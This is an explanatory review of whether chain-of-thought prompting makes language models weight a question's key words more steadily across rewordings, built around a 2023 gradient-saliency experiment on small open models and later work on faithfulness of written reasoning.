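# Few-shot reasoning under question rewording, and whether chain-of-thought steadies a model's use of the question

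## Rewording, worked examples and written reasoning: the two claims at issue

A large language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. It sometimes gives different answers to two wordings of a question that mean the same thing. For example, a question might begin with a coin that is heads up. One wording continues, "Maybelle flips the coin. Shalonda does not flip the coin." Another continues, "Maybelle flips the coin, but Shalonda does not." Both then ask whether the coin is still heads up. The right answer to both is no, because one person has turned the coin over once.

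Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, proposed that written reasoning helps a model handle rewording. They suggested that when a model writes out its steps before answering, it weights the important words of a question more steadily from one wording to the next. This proposal combines a claim about the model's inner workings with a hope about its answers, and each needs its own evidence.

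Sensitivity to wording matters in practice because people who want the same information rarely phrase their questions the same way. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that phrasing varies with language proficiency, cultural background and dialect, so a model that is sensitive to wording may serve some users worse than others for no good reason. Benchmarks, the standard test sets for models, usually contain a single wording of each question. If rewording turns some of a model's right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, its score hardly changes and does not reveal the instability. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a generator to find rewordings that keep a question's meaning but still produce a wrong answer. Larger models made fewer errors on any single rewording, but they too failed on the worst ones.

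### From worked examples to trained reasoning

A model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-J, the small open model at the centre of Wu and colleagues' experiments, takes in "thrice" as two tokens, "thr" and "ice". The prompt is the text a user supplies, which can contain more than the question. An exemplar is a solved question-and-answer pair that the user places before the question to be answered. Few-shot prompting means including a handful of exemplars in the prompt.

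The Maybelle question is an exemplar from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Wu and colleagues wrote the second wording. Their prompts each held eight exemplars. Under standard few-shot prompting, the Maybelle question comes with only the statement that the answer is no. A new question follows the eighth question-and-answer pair, such as one in which Delphine flips the coin and Wesley does not, and the model continues the pattern by answering it.

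In chain-of-thought prompting, the exemplars also contain reasoning. The Maybelle question is now followed by roughly this text: only Maybelle flipped the coin, so there was one flip, which is an odd number; the coin started heads up, so it ends tails up; the answer is no. A sufficiently large model given eight such exemplars will write similar steps about Delphine and Wesley, called its chain of thought, before it answers.

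The two Maybelle exemplars word their questions differently but give the same reasoning, word for word, which makes the hypothesis appealing. The reasoning reduces either wording to "one flip", and after that the original phrasing no longer matters. But people wrote those steps, and only experiments can show whether a model's own steps bring different wordings to the same point.

Reasoning steps helped when they came before the answer, where they became part of the text from which the model predicted it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Wei and colleagues tried exemplars that gave the reasoning only after the answer, and accuracy stayed close to that of standard prompting. The same happened when they had the model write a row of dots in place of an equation, so extra output alone did not explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting.

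Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with about 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than with standard prompting. On coin questions with as many people as the exemplars, Google's PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, did well even with standard prompting, but the smaller LaMDA did not. When the questions had more people than the exemplars, standard prompting failed and chain-of-thought prompting did better.

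Later, *Chain of Draft* (2025) also found large gains in newer models, using 250 coin questions that the researchers generated, with four people in each. GPT-4o got 73.2% right with standard prompting and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2%, while both got every question right with chain-of-thought prompting. Each question had only one wording, however, so these scores don't show how the models would do with another.

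In 2022 the reasoning came from the prompt alone, without retraining. Many models from 2025 and 2026 were trained to reason, largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to right answers. These models reason at length without exemplars and often review their own steps. In reasoning mode, they do this before answering. Some models let the user switch this mode off, and Faghih and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen 3, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, with it on and off.

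The difference affects what a comparison can show. A researcher who moves from standard to chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write steps, but also lengthens the exemplars in front of the question. With a reasoning mode, the prompt can stay the same. A result about prompted reasoning in a small model from 2023 may not carry over to trained reasoning in a current one, so it would need to be tested there.

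### When two wordings mean the same thing

A change of answer counts against a model only if the question has stayed the same. Two wordings are semantically equivalent when they rest on the same assumptions, ask for the same thing and have the same correct answer. To check this, Faghih and colleagues had one language model judge whether the original and the rewording were interchangeable in the same context. A second model then tested whether each wording entailed the other. Entailment in one direction is too weak a test, since "Maybelle flips the coin with her left hand" entails "Maybelle flips the coin", even though the shorter sentence does not specify which hand she uses.

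Five human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of wordings. Their agreement with the automatic verdict was good, ranging from 92% to 98% across datasets, but they still disputed about one pair in thirteen on the maths problems in GSM8K, where agreement was lowest.

Rewording a question can change its meaning, a danger Faghih and colleagues call "meaning drift". Replacing "flips" with "tosses" in the coin question, for example, leaves a natural sentence but no definite answer, because a tossed coin lands at random. Even "flips" can be read that way. *Code Prompting* (2023) added a note to its coin questions that "flip" here means "reverse", but a model still answered in one case that the result depended on the outcome of a flip by someone named Olson.

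Even careful hand-editing can let a question's meaning drift. One of the GSM8K problems that Wu and colleagues reworded involves a set of twins and a set of triplets. It says that a twin is seven years older than a triplet and that "their combined ages" come to 44, then asks how old a twin is. The answer is 25.5 if "their" means one twin and one triplet, and 13 if it means all five children. The reworded version states that the total covers both sets, so its answer is 13. A model that answered 25.5 to the original and 13 to the rewording would look inconsistent, even though each answer fits the wording of its question.

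### Steadier answers and steadier weighting

The hypothesis contains two claims, and both compare a model that reasons with one that does not:

- (a) Reasoning makes a model's answers agree more often across wordings of the same question.
- (b) Reasoning makes the weighting of the relevant tokens vary less across those wordings.

Claim (a) concerns answer consistency, which is separate from correctness. A model that answers yes to every coin question is perfectly consistent, but it gets the Maybelle question wrong in every wording. Claim (b) concerns the relevant tokens, which are those that people judge necessary for the answer. For the coin questions, Wu and colleagues chose "heads", "tails", "up", "does", "not" and forms of "flip".

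Wu and colleagues gathered evidence for (b) but only suggested the step from (b) to (a), writing that steadier weighting "may induce" more consistently accurate answers. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the observation and the suggestion in consecutive sentences, so a quick reader could mistake the two for a single finding.

Weighting can mean at least two measurable things. Current language models contain many small components called attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head draws information from the tokens before it in shares that add up to one, and each share is called an attention weight. When the model processes the second half of the Maybelle question, for instance, one head might give "flips" a weight of 0.6 and spread the rest over other words.

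A saliency score starts from the other end. The model represents each input token as a list of numbers. Nudge those numbers slightly, and the model's preference for its final answer shifts a little, or a lot. The gradient is the mathematical measure of that shift, and a saliency score condenses it into one number per token. (Some versions also take account of the token's actual values, and so estimate what the word contributed to the answer as well as how sensitive the answer is to it.)

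Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, contrasted attention with saliency. An attention weight belongs to one point in the computation, and by then the representation at the position of "flips" may already contain information from its neighbours. A saliency method usually follows the entire path from input word to output. Bastings and Filippova concluded that a developer who wants to know which words mattered for a prediction should use saliency, but they acknowledged that it has limits and that some saliency methods give unreliable results.

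The two measures can disagree badly. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared them in recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means the two measures put the words in the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. It was higher in simpler networks without the recurrent part, from 0.48 to 0.84, so the disagreement depends on the kind of model. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a milder conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, finding that attention "noisily predicts" how important parts of the input are but is not a fail-safe guide.

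The terminology is also confusing. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) reports that attention and saliency behave very similarly in chain-of-thought reasoning. But it defines a saliency score as an attention weight multiplied by its own gradient, so the score tends to follow attention. Wu and colleagues write of a model that has to "spread its attention" over more tokens, although they measured only gradients. In statements of the hypothesis, "attention" usually means how much weight each part of the question gets, however that is measured.

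Claim (a) can hold without (b). Suppose that, without reasoning, a model gets the first Maybelle wording right and the second wrong. With reasoning, it writes "one flip" for both and answers no both times. The answers agree because the written steps agree, but the model may have relied on "not" in the first wording and "but" in the second, so that its weighting varies as much as before. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights can produce the same output. One of their networks judged a film review to be clearly negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". They then built an alternative set of attention weights that favoured "was", left the rest of the network unchanged, and got practically the same judgement. They worked with single texts and older networks, so their result shows that such cases are possible, but not how common they are in current models.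 Similarly, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), two models with the same accuracy can yield contradictory accounts of which parts of one input mattered.

The following example of (b) without (a) is invented. Suppose a model computes a score for yes and a score for no, and gives the answer with the higher score. Without reasoning, the word "not" has a saliency score of 0.2 in one wording and 0.7 in the other. With reasoning, its saliency scores are 0.40 and 0.41, which is far steadier. But if the scores for yes and no are nearly equal, the small difference that remains can still change the answer from no in the first wording to yes in the second. The size of a saliency score also doesn't show which answer the word favours. "Not" could push towards no in one wording and just as hard towards yes in the other, and a comparison of sizes alone, which is what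 Wu and colleagues reported, would show no change.

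## The 2023 gradient experiment on reworded questions

The hypothesis comes from a poster that Wu and colleagues at Harvard presented at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. They wanted to know why chain-of-thought prompting works, and they measured gradients because they doubted they could find out from the written steps. Earlier research had found that models that wrote incorrect steps still got 80–90% of the gain in accuracy, so a fluent chain of thought might reveal little about how a model reached its answer.

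The researchers expected chain-of-thought prompting to raise the saliency scores of the relevant tokens, but the scores fell. They also expected the scores to vary less when someone reworded the question and when the model answered the same question many times. These two predictions mostly held.

### Models, questions and labelled words

The experiments used three open-weight models: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). Computing a gradient requires access to a model's internals, which ruled out closed models, and the researchers lacked the computing power for larger open ones. All three models are far below the size at which Wei and colleagues saw chain-of-thought prompting start to help. Wu and colleagues argued that such prompting could change how a small model processes a question even where it did not improve the answer.

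Each model answered 50 questions from each of four datasets. The researchers took maths problems of 200 characters or fewer from GSM8K, to keep them manageable for small models. They wrote the 50 coin questions (CoinFlip) themselves, with two people in each. They also used multiple-choice questions about everyday life from CommonsenseQA, and excerpts from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), 25 positive and 25 negative, for the model to classify.

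The researchers reworded only the maths and coin questions, and did so by hand. In the maths problems, they mostly moved clauses around or split sentences. For example, "In 10 years, Melanie will be 18 years old" became "Melanie will be 18 years old in 10 years". They changed the coin questions more freely, turning "Delphine flips the coin. Wesley does not flip the coin" into "Delphine begins by flipping the coin. Wesley chooses not to flip the coin." One rewrite also fixed a mistake in the original problem, which gives the combined age of Peter, Paul and Jean but then compares Paul with John. The new version uses "John" throughout.

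The exemplars changed along with the questions. For the reworded datasets, the researchers also reworded the questions in the exemplars, so a comparison between the two versions is a comparison between two whole prompts. (The published prompt for CommonsenseQA has seven exemplars instead of eight.)

Before running any model, the researchers listed the relevant tokens of every question. For the maths problems, these were mostly numbers and operations. The list for the Melanie problem, which asks when her age will be "thrice" what it is now, was "10", "18", "thr" and "ice". They used one list for all the original coin questions and added "did" and "flipping" for the reworded ones. The list for the reworded questions left out the tokens of "doesn't", which appears in four of the 50, so the negation in those four did not count as relevant. The researchers acknowledged that the choice of tokens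 for film reviews and everyday questions was a matter of judgement.

### Four ways to score a word

The scores come from Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Write $y^*$ for the first token of the model's answer, $\mathbf{x}'$ for all the text before it, and $f(y^* \mid \mathbf{x}')$ for the logit of that answer token. Each earlier token enters the model as a list of numbers $x$, its embedding. The gradient

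$$g(x) = \nabla_x f(y^* \mid \mathbf{x}')$$

is a list of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the logit would change if the matching number in the embedding went up slightly.

The first score, the L1 norm, adds up the absolute values of those entries:

$$S_{GN}(x) = \lVert g(x) \rVert_1$$

The second, gradient times input, multiplies each entry by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

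$$S_{GI}(x) = g(x) \cdot x$$

The sign of gradient times input shows whether a token raises or lowers the logit, whereas the L1 norm is never negative and so shows only the size of the gradient.

Both scores also have a contrastive form, which concerns the model's preference for its answer over one particular alternative, the foil $y_f^*$. It replaces the gradient of one logit with the gradient of the difference between two:

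$$g^*(x) = \nabla_x \left( f(y^* \mid \mathbf{x}') - f(y_f^* \mid \mathbf{x}') \right)$$

$$S^*_{GN}(x) = \lVert g^*(x) \rVert_1 \qquad S^*_{GI}(x) = g^*(x) \cdot x$$

An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how much the four scores can differ. Suppose "not" has the embedding (0.5, −1), the gradient for the answer "no" is (0.3, 0.2), and the gradient for "yes" is (−0.1, 0.2). The L1 norm for "no" is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Gradient times input is 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, so by that score "not" counts slightly against the answer "no". The difference between the gradients is (0.4, 0), because the second number is the same in both and cancels out. The contrastive L1 norm is therefore 0.4, and contrastive gradient times input is 0.2, so by this last score "not" counts towards "no" over "yes".

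Yin and Neubig introduced contrastive scores because ordinary scores tend to highlight the wrong words in a language model's input. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary gradient times input gives most of the credit to "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing" ending. The contrastive version highlights "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking". Yin and Neubig also tested the scores on sentences where a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should matter. The contrastive scores identified that word more reliably overall, and the ordinary ones did not always beat random numbers. They ran these tests on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, in the same sizes that Wu and colleagues later used.

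### The computation for one coin question

For the question about Delphine and Wesley, the computation goes as follows.

1. The researchers put the exemplars and the question into one prompt. The model continues it, always taking the token with the highest logit.
2. With standard exemplars, a model that follows the pattern writes "The answer is no." With chain-of-thought exemplars, it writes its reasoning first.
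3. The researchers find the answer token, "no". Everything before it now counts as fixed input, including the model's own reasoning. The scores therefore leave out any influence that "not" had on what the model wrote in that reasoning.
4. They compute the gradient of the logit for "no" with respect to every earlier token, and from it the two ordinary scores. With "yes" as the foil, they compute the two contrastive ones.
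5. They keep the scores of the relevant tokens in the question, such as "heads", "flips" and "not", and compare the average size of those scores, ignoring signs.

When an answer spans several tokens, as a long number can, the analysis uses only the first token. It excludes questions that the model never answers.

Maths problems and everyday questions have no single opposite answer to serve as the foil. For these two datasets, the researchers used the correct answer instead and computed contrastive scores only when the model was wrong.

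### Relevant words scored lower with reasoning

In GPT-J, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the average score of the relevant tokens on all four datasets, by all four measures. The scores fell even for the film reviews, where GPT-J's accuracy went up. The smaller models showed the same tendency, most clearly on the coin and maths questions. Wu and colleagues had expected the scores to rise, because reasoning might help a model concentrate on the important words.

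The researchers' explanation is "dilution". The chain-of-thought prompt has longer exemplars, and the model adds its own reasoning, so the influence on the answer is spread over many more tokens. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Unlike attention weights, saliency scores don't sum to a fixed total, so they need not fall just because the text gets longer. One way to test the explanation would have been to pad the standard exemplars to the length of the chain-of-thought ones.

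Two further observations fit the idea that influence moved elsewhere. First, large scores were more common with standard prompting among both relevant and irrelevant tokens, so the fall was not limited to the relevant ones. Second, in a map of the scores for a single film review, the tokens right before the answer scored highest with standard prompting. With chain-of-thought prompting, all the scores were smaller, but earlier tokens counted for relatively more, and the word "positively" in the model's own reasoning stood out by the L1 norm. A model that has just written that a phrase is positive can take its answer from that sentence and rely less on the review.

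### The gap between wordings

The hypothesis comes from the second experiment. For both standard and chain-of-thought prompting, the researchers compared the relevant tokens' average score on the original questions with their average score on the reworded ones.

GPT-J's average scores on the maths problems differed widely between the two wordings with standard prompting but were nearly the same with chain-of-thought prompting. It showed the same pattern on all four scores for the coin questions. GPT-2 XL also showed the pattern on both datasets, and GPT-Neo showed it on the maths problems. The exception was GPT-Neo on the coin questions, where, in the researchers' words, the trend "does not seem to quite hold". Five of the six combinations of model and dataset therefore supported the prediction.

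The researchers published these results only as plots, without a table of scores or a significance test, so there is no exact figure for how much the gap shrank. They cited the much smaller range of the vertical axis in the chain-of-thought plots as a further sign of steadiness. But all the scores were smaller with chain-of-thought, and gaps between smaller scores are usually smaller too, even when they are just as large in proportion.

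The comparison also uses averages over a whole dataset. If rewording raised the score of "not" in one coin question and lowered it equally in another, the average would not change. Claim (b) is about the same question in two wordings, so a paired comparison of each question's two wordings would have tested it more directly.

### Twenty answers to the same question

The third experiment kept the wording fixed and varied the model's output. The researchers picked five questions from each dataset and had the model answer each one 20 times. At every step the model now drew its next token at random from the ten most likely, so its reasoning and answers could differ from run to run. The researchers plotted the relevant tokens' scores for all 20 runs, using the largest score when a token appeared more than once in a question.

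The scores were closer together with chain-of-thought prompting than with standard prompting. On one maths problem, the difference was clear for GPT-J by all four measures but less distinct for GPT-Neo. The researchers noted that the coin questions and film reviews are a hard test for chain-of-thought, because standard prompting allows only two answers there, which leaves the scores little room to vary. They still judged many of the chain-of-thought clusters on these tasks to be very tight.

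They also counted how many different outputs each question produced, but the counts do not show whether chain-of-thought made the answers steadier. They counted different final answers for standard prompting but different combinations of reasoning and answer for chain-of-thought, so two chain-of-thought runs that reached the same answer in different words counted as two outputs. On a maths problem about how many lemons Tim picks in a decade from five trees that each give six a year, GPT-J gave nine different answers in 20 runs with standard prompting. With chain-of-thought it produced nine different combinations, which could include anywhere from one to nine different answers.

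### Accuracy on the same questions

Wu and colleagues also published how many questions each model got right. All figures are out of 50.

| Model and prompting | Coin, original | Coin, reworded | Maths, original | Maths, reworded | CommonsenseQA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, standard | 37 | 37 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 25 |
| GPT-J, chain-of-thought | 37 | 35 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 32 |
| GPT-Neo, standard | 35 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 25 |
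| GPT-Neo, chain-of-thought | 29 | 36 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 34 |
| GPT-2 XL, standard | 18 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| GPT-2 XL, chain-of-thought | 25 | 25 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 38 |

GPT-J solved only one to three of the 50 maths problems, whatever the wording or prompt, and the other models did no better. Wu and colleagues chose the plots for these problems as their main illustration of steadier scores. GPT-J's scores may well have been steadier with chain-of-thought prompting, but the model still got almost every problem wrong.

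The models did better on the coin questions, but their totals did not consistently follow the saliency scores. After rewording, GPT-Neo's total of right answers fell from 35 to 27 with standard prompting but rose from 29 to 36 with chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-Neo on the coin questions was also the only combination where the saliency scores did not become steadier with chain-of-thought. GPT-J's total did not change with standard prompting and fell by two with chain-of-thought, although its saliency scores had become steadier. GPT-2 XL's total rose by eight with standard prompting and did not change with chain-of-thought, as the hypothesis would suggest. With only 50 questions, changes of seven or eight could be due to chance.

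GPT-2 XL could have kept its total steady without using the question at all. It got 25 of the 50 coin questions right in both wordings, and because exactly half of the questions have the answer yes, a model that always gave the same answer would get the same score. Equal totals can also hide changed answers. With standard prompting, GPT-J got 37 right in both wordings, but if the 13 questions it got wrong in one wording were all different from the 13 it got wrong in the other, it changed its answer on 26 of the 50. The researchers did not report how often a model gave the same answer to both wordings of a question, which is the figure needed for claim (a).

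The researchers read GPT-J's reasoning on the two datasets without rewordings. On CommonsenseQA, the reasoning mentioned the right option for 16 of the 19 right answers, but also for seven wrong ones. For example, when asked what small door people keep canned goods behind, GPT-J wrote that only a cupboard was a small door, then chose option C, the kitchen. On the film reviews, 30 of 32 right answers had sound reasons by the researchers' standard, and so did eight wrong answers. The researchers skipped this check for the coin and maths questions because it was unclear what sound reasoning would be. It is therefore unknown how often the models' steps on the reworded questions made sense, or whether both wordings led to the same steps.

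### Stated limits and later work

The researchers acknowledged most of the weaknesses. They called for larger models, more questions and more datasets. They proposed having software or paid crowdworkers choose the relevant tokens, and having crowdworkers write the rewordings. They noted that different gradient methods gave very different values, and suggested trying other interpretability tools to see whether the pattern held.

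As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on larger or newer models, though the researchers described repeating the experiment on larger models as an immediate next step. The method would work on any model with open weights.

The closest later work used the same L1 score for another purpose. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, replaced some of the words in a model's input and recorded how often its answer changed. Their measure, which they call sensitivity, is

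$$s = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of altered inputs and $f_m$ is how often the most common answer occurs among the altered inputs and the original. If seven of ten answers agree, sensitivity is 0.3. They computed gradient scores for several kinds of prompt in GPT-J and related models, but not for chain-of-thought prompts, so they could not confirm or contradict the 2023 result.

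In GPT-JT, a further-trained version of GPT-J, saliency did correlate with how often answers changed. Answers changed less often when the surrounding instructions had much higher saliency scores than the words open to alteration (correlation −0.76). However, some of the prompts gave away the correct answer, and without them the correlation weakened to −0.57, which is not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.08). The finding also concerns which part of the prompt has the higher scores, not whether those scores stay the same when the question changes.

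Lu and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting in three larger models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and Flan-T5 with 11 billion. Average sensitivity rose from 0.23 with an instruction-only prompt to 0.27 with chain-of-thought, and accuracy rose from 71% to 73%. If chain-of-thought steadied a model's use of the question, we would expect sensitivity to fall. The rise is only weak evidence against that hypothesis, though, because replacing words can change the meaning of a question.

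Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the contrastive idea to the newer Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 models, using a different technique that traces influence backwards through the network layer by layer. They compared datasets, model sizes and stages of training, but did not set out to test rewordings. They, too, lacked the computing power to study models of 8 billion parameters or more. They found the results informative about some of the models' failures but not others.

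They also chose a different token to explain. Wu and colleagues always started from the final answer, whereas Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the model left a correct path, and required that swapping in another token there returned it to a correct one. They found such a token and replacement for 41% of the failures on maths problems and for about a fifth or fewer on the other benchmarks. The choice matters when a model reasons in writing, because if GPT-J makes a mistake in its first line of arithmetic and copies the wrong number through to the end, a gradient taken at the final answer will mostly capture the copying.

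## Whether steadier gradient scores show steadier use of the question

A model uses a question steadily if each important word affects its answer about as much in one wording as in another. For instance, removing "not" from the Maybelle question should weaken the model's preference for "no" by a similar amount in either wording. Wu and colleagues measured gradients rather than these effects, and most of their comparisons showed steadier average gradient scores with chain-of-thought prompting. But gradient scores can become steadier for reasons unrelated to how a model uses the question.

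### Smaller scores have smaller gaps

Suppose that when the model answers directly, "flips" scores 0.40 in the original wording and 0.60 in the reworded one. With reasoning, it scores 0.04 and 0.06. The gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.02, but rewording still raises the score by 50%. Dividing every score by ten would have the same effect without changing the importance of each word relative to the others. Wu and colleagues stated their prediction in terms of variance, which exaggerates the effect. Because variance squares the differences, it falls a hundredfold in this example.

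The coefficient of variation corrects for scale by dividing the standard deviation by the mean:

$$CV = \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}$$

Without reasoning, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.10, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 0.2. With reasoning, the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the coefficient is still 0.2. If the two scores with reasoning had been 0.049 and 0.051, the coefficient would have dropped to 0.02, and shrinking all the scores by the same factor could not explain that drop. The coefficient is unreliable when the mean is close to zero, which can happen with gradient times input because positive and negative scores cancel out. One could also compare each word's share of the sum of the absolute scores in its question.

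The chain-of-thought plots cover a smaller vertical range, which magnifies gaps between scores. If the maths scores for the two wordings still looked level there, they were probably close in proportion too. That would support the hypothesis, but only the underlying numbers could confirm it.

Absolute gaps may also matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer will flip. The scores describe changes in a logit, so a smaller gap means that rewording changes a word's direct effect on that logit less. But claim (b) is about how a model weights the words of a question, and the relative measure is the right one for that.

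### The route through the written reasoning

A question can influence the final answer directly, when the model draws on it while answering, and indirectly, by shaping the reasoning the model writes first. The gradient is computed with the written reasoning held fixed, so it does not measure the indirect influence.

The gradient scores cover only part of the question's influence with chain-of-thought prompting, but almost all of it with standard prompting, because the model then writes little more than "The answer is" before it answers. The comparison between the two kinds of prompting is therefore uneven.

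Suppose a model is given the coin question in which Delphine flips the coin and Wesley does not. With the original wording, it correctly counts one flip and answers no. In the reworded version Wesley "chooses not to flip the coin", and the model writes that both people flipped it, counts two flips and answers yes. Both times it bases its final answer on its own count, so "not" might have a gradient score of 0.04 in both versions. The scores would be steady even though the model took account of "not" only in the original wording.

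The 2023 prompts encouraged this kind of reading off. In every maths exemplar, the reasoning reaches the result before the final answer repeats it, as in "9+20 is 29. The answer is 29." A model that follows the pattern can copy a number it has just written. Copying depends little on the question, so the question's words would get low scores in any wording, and the scores would differ little between wordings. Both main findings of the experiment, lower scores and steadier scores, could therefore come from copying.

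This objection is much weaker if the answer does not really depend on the reasoning. A model might compute its answer as soon as it has read the question and then generate steps that fit it. In that case, a gradient calculated without accounting for how the steps were generated would still capture most of the question's effect on the answer.

### Replacing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran this test on five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of two-option question. For each combination of model and question type, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis and had it answer at once. In 18 of the 20 combinations,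 at most 20% of the answers changed. For most of the question types, they could also predict the final answer well from the model's internal state before it had written any reasoning.

Those results suggest that the answer often comes before the reasoning. But when Cox and colleagues slightly edited the reasoning so that it implied the wrong option, between 10% and 78% of the answers changed. The contrast was sharpest on questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima, where removing the reasoning changed 2–14% of answers and misleading reasoning changed 52–78%. The models usually gave the same answer without their reasoning, but they often followed it when it was wrong. Misleading reasoning is also closer to what happens when a new wording causes a mistake, because the model is then working from a wrong step rather than missing one.

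Early prediction worked worst on logic puzzles, the task where reasoning helped most overall. Gemma 2 9B, for example, solved 65% of them without reasoning and 90% with it. The gradient may therefore miss the most on tasks where chain-of-thought is useful. Cox and colleagues also tested one model trained to reason, GPT-OSS 20B. Its answers were harder to predict in advance on three of the four tasks, and the researchers suspect that such models mostly work out the answer during the reasoning.

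Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a task that a model cannot answer from memory. Qwen3-4B had to follow chains of two to six facts about made-up names and state each intermediate name. Without changing the text, the researchers then replaced the model's activations at one stated step with activations from a run in which that step gave a different name. The answer switched to the one the new name implied in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced activations at a random position. Changing the name in the text itself switched the answer in 88.2% of cases, so editing the text gave a somewhat inflated estimate of how much the model relied on its original steps. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate for replaced activations fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step ones.

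*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) traces a further flaw in some experiments that corrupt reasoning to the sentence that states the answer. When Garcia corrupted the last third of the reasoning on GSM8K problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell by 76 percentage points. After Garcia deleted the final statement of the answer, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. When correct reasoning was followed by a wrong statement of the answer, models with about 7 billion parameters got almost nothing right, but Qwen 2.5 32B followed the wrong statement only about 1% of the time. Cox and colleagues had avoided this problem by never stating the answer in their misleading reasoning. Garcia's models are newer than GPT-J, but those of a similar size showed a strong tendency to copy the stated answer, which makes it more plausible that copying explains the 2023 scores.

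Models trained to reason can often recover from a bad step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine such models partway through their reasoning, altered it and let them continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, even after a false mathematical statement or a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted. But rephrasing the reasoning without changing its content lowered accuracy. The rephrased text contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait", which seem to prompt a model to check its work. The study used only problems that all nine models could solve, so recovery may be less common on harder ones. For these models, two wordings could lead to different reasoning and still end in the same answer.

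Some newer methods also count influence that passes through the reasoning. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, scored how much each generated sentence drew on everything before it, then traced those scores back to the prompt. Suppose 10% of the influence on the answer comes directly from the sentence about Wesley and 90% comes from a reasoning step, and half of the influence on that step comes from the same sentence. The sentence's total share is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, whereas a direct score would show only 0.1.

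This approach picked out the relevant sentences in maths problems padded with irrelevant ones better than direct scores did in 17 of 20 comparisons. With integrated gradients, a relative of the 2023 scores, it helped in two models and did very slightly worse in two others. The approach also discards negative influence, so it cannot show that a word counted against an answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) suggests another option, which is to sample many continuations and compare the final answers the model gives after writing a given sentence with those it gives after writing one with a different meaning instead.

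### What else changed between the prompts

Wu and colleagues reworded the exemplars' questions but not their reasoning, so rewording changed a smaller share of the chain-of-thought prompt than of the standard prompt. In the original Maybelle exemplar, the question takes up 21 of 25 words under standard prompting and 21 of 61 under chain-of-thought prompting. The gradient scores may have been steadier under chain-of-thought prompting simply because more of the prompt stayed the same.

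Arguably, the shared reasoning is part of what chain-of-thought prompting offers, and any steadiness it brings is a real benefit. The question to be answered also changed just as much under both kinds of prompting. But people who rephrase a question do not normally rewrite the examples before it, so an experiment with fixed examples would be closer to ordinary use.

The contrastive scores for the maths problems have a different limitation, because they exist only for wrong answers. This hardly biased the selection, since GPT-J solved almost none of the problems. But the scores show only what led the model to choose a wrong number over the right one. If they were steadier with chain-of-thought, the model was making its mistakes in a steadier way. Scoring only wrong answers would also fail with a capable model, because one that solved 48 of the 50 problems would leave two to analyse.

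The agreement between the four kinds of score is also weaker support than it seems. All four come from gradients in the same model at the same answer token, so a quirk in those gradients could affect every score. Agreement across the three models is better evidence, though all three answered the same small set of questions.

### How far gradient scores can be trusted

A gradient describes how the model's output would respond to a very small change in its input. Removing a word is a large change and can have a quite different effect. Suppose a coin question includes two statements that Wesley left the coin alone, and either is enough for the model to answer no. Slightly weakening either one changes nothing, so both score near zero, although removing both would flip the answer. Because of this effect, called saturation, a word can score close to zero in every wording and so look steady, however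 much the model relies on it.

Wu and colleagues avoided one common form of saturation by using logits, which have no upper limit. A probability can barely rise once it is close to 1. Components inside the model can still saturate. Some methods average the gradient over many points between a neutral input and the real one. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), this typically makes the result less sensitive to the gradient at any single point.

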